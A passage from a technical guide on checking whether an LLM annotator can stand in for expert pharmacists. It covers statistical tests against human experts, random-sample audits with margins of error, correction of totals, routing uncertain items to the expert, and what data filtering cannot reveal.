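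Because the annotator is much cheaper, the test allows it to fall short by a margin ε. It beats the pharmacist if

share for the annotator > share for the pharmacist − ε

by more than chance would explain. Here the shortfall is 4 points with a standard error of 4.5. The annotator passes easily with ε = 0.2, the value Calderon and colleagues use when the humans are experts, but fails with ε = 0.1. The developer repeats the comparison with each of the other pharmacists set aside, corrects for having run three tests, and accepts the annotator if it beats at least half of them.

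A margin of 0.2 is generous for advice about medicines. It reflects the cost of experts' time but not the harm a mistake could cause. A smaller margin needs more data, typically 100 to 150 items at ε = 0.1, and in three of the ten datasets none of the item counts the researchers tried was enough for a pass.

The result can also differ between criteria. On images of skin lesions, every model passed the test for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The hospital should therefore test the annotator separately on doses, warnings and clarity, because a pass on clarity could hide a failure on doses.

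Any change to the prompt requires repeating the test. Calderon and colleagues added four randomly chosen examples to the prompts of four models on five datasets, and the model's chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen person rose in 13 of the 20 cases. The largest gains were in rating summaries, where GPT-4o-mini's chance rose from 53 to 79 percent, probably because the examples showed how people used the scale. On emotional support for young people, the same change lowered GPT-4o's chance from 82 to 75 percent.

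The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items, and busy pharmacists may each manage only some of them. AltRA-Test, from Omar and colleagues, drops this requirement, although every item still needs at least three human labels. It works by resampling:

1. Draw a new set of items at random from the labelled ones, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and compute the panel's agreement, R_h, as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.
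3. Replace one label per item with the annotator's, and compute the mixed panel's agreement, R_m.
4. Record R_m − R_h + 0.1(1 − R_h).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The annotator passes if at least 95 percent of the recorded values are above zero.

The last term in step 4 is the margin, which shrinks as human agreement rises. The annotator may lower the pharmacists' agreement by 0.04 if it is 0.60, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.90. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88 percent of annotators that were more accurate than the simulated people. With 200 items it accepted 98 percent, and it accepted fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate ones.

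One real dataset, a set of labelled photographs, had known answers to check the verdicts against. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means very little when human annotators barely agree with each other. A simulated annotator that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall without matching the views of a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

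The pharmacists must label the test items without seeing the annotator's verdicts. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five workers chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38 percent when those labels were highlighted in advance. Seeing the verdicts would raise the pharmacists' agreement with the annotator and with one another, so both figures in the comparison would be too high.

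Neither test can detect a mistake that the annotator shares with the experts. Both are also easier to apply to labels than to prose, so the hospital would need to reduce each comment to a few decisions, such as whether the draft is safe to send, and test those.

### Auditing a random sample

A test on 100 items shows whether the annotator is a reasonable substitute for an expert, but not how many of the 20,000 items it got wrong. For that, the developer draws a random sample of the finished annotations and has the pharmacist judge the same drafts independently. If they agree on a share p of n items, the 95 percent margin is about

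1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 85 percent agreement on 300 items, this gives 4 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 81 and 89 percent.

| Items audited | Margin at 85 percent agreement (points either way) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 300 | 4 |
| 1,200 | 2 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The margin applies only to the whole sample. If 30 of the 300 drafts concern children's doses, the margin for agreement on those 30 is about 13 points.

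The audit can also correct the annotator's totals. Suppose the annotator calls 70 percent of all 20,000 drafts acceptable. On the 300 audited drafts it calls 72 percent acceptable, while the pharmacist calls 64 percent acceptable. The annotator is 8 points too lenient on the sample, so the developer subtracts 8 points from the overall figure:

70 + (64 − 72) = 62 percent

The pharmacist's 64 percent is also a fair estimate, but it comes from only 300 drafts, which the annotator judged to be slightly better than average. The corrected figure accounts for this difference.

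The corrected estimate is also more precise than the pharmacist's figure alone. Suppose the annotator produced the 8-point gap by approving 35 drafts that the pharmacist rejected and rejecting 11 that the pharmacist approved, so the two agreed on about 85 percent of drafts. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.4 for the pharmacist's figure. The pharmacist would have to judge about 470 drafts to get the same precision without the annotator. This correction is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Omar and colleagues list as one way to correct estimates made with model labels. The closer the annotator's verdicts are to the expert's, the more expert labels the method saves.

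This corrects the total but not the individual labels. These figures imply that the annotator has approved about 2,300 drafts, out of 20,000, that the pharmacist would reject, and the audit identifies only the 35 in the sample. The developer can learn more from what those 35 have in common than from their number. If most of them lack a warning about alcohol, the developer can add a line to the rubric and annotate the drafts again. Auditing the second round requires a fresh sample, because the developer has already used the first to improve the rubric.

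A random sample can miss rare faults. A fault that doesn't appear in 300 items could still affect up to 1 percent of the data, or 200 drafts. Reading a separate batch of outputs where errors would do the most harm is therefore worthwhile. These might be the highest-scored outputs, where Argilla found UltraFeedback responses wrongly scored 10. The developer must leave this batch out of the estimate because it doesn't represent the whole dataset.

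### Sending hard items to the expert

After the audit, the pharmacist may still have time to correct some labels. Suppose the pharmacist can review 1,000 more drafts and the annotator is wrong on 15 percent of all drafts. A random 1,000 would contain about 150 mistakes. If the developer could pick 1,000 with an error rate of 45 percent, the pharmacist would find 450, but about 2,500 mistakes would remain in the rest of the data.

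In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose which items get human labels and which get model labels. They collected both kinds of preference label for 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mixture of the two. The method chooses the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Reward models trained on these mixtures did better than those trained on only human or only model labels, and the method also worked on three other datasets.

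Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and model labels, but they did not choose which items needed a human label. The difference between their result and Miranda and colleagues' suggests that this choice matters more than the mixing. In Miranda and colleagues' data, human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. That study measured the quality of reward models, which is an uncertain guide to how well a student model will write.

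A simpler rule is to send the pharmacist the items the annotator is least sure about. Signs of doubt include a preference label near 0.5 and an answer that changes when the responses are swapped. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies the same idea between models, passing a reward model's uncertain cases to a slower and more capable judge. Disagreement between annotators can also determine which items to send. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed the items on which people and the model disagreed and decided the final labels.

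Low confidence doesn't reveal every kind of labeling error. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared step labels from sampled continuations with human labels on 3,400 solutions. It measured a model's confidence as the share of the model's own attempts at the problem that were correct. When the model placed the first error too early, its confidence was usually low, because it had failed to finish a sound solution. But when a strong Qwen model overlooked an error or placed it too late, its confidence was mostly high, because it solved the problem so reliably that it recovered from the faulty step.

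This weakness comes from making labels out of continuations, so a prompted annotator may not share it. The hospital can use its audit to check whether the annotator's mistakes are concentrated in its low-confidence verdicts. If many mistakes are in high-confidence verdicts, the hospital would do better to choose items by subject, sending the pharmacist every draft about pregnancy or children's doses regardless of the annotator's confidence. Either way, the estimate of overall accuracy should exclude the pharmacist's corrections of items chosen by confidence or subject.

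### What no filter on the data can show

A filter checks only the items in the set, so it can't detect missing topics. If no draft concerns breastfeeding, every comment can be right and the student model will still learn nothing about it. Filtering can also create such gaps, because the items that fail a check tend to be the hard ones. Developers can find these losses by counting the items on each topic before and after filtering, but only for topics they have thought to list.

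Hidden traits can also remain in the data after an expert has approved every word. Correct data can still be bad for a particular student. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the exercise solutions that made Chen and colleagues' model less reliable.

The developer can learn about such effects only by training a student, though a small trial run is enough to begin with. The pharmacist writes new questions, including some on subjects missing from the data, and compares the student's answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the trained student does worse, the cause may be the choice of drafts or the training method, even if the feedback passed every check.
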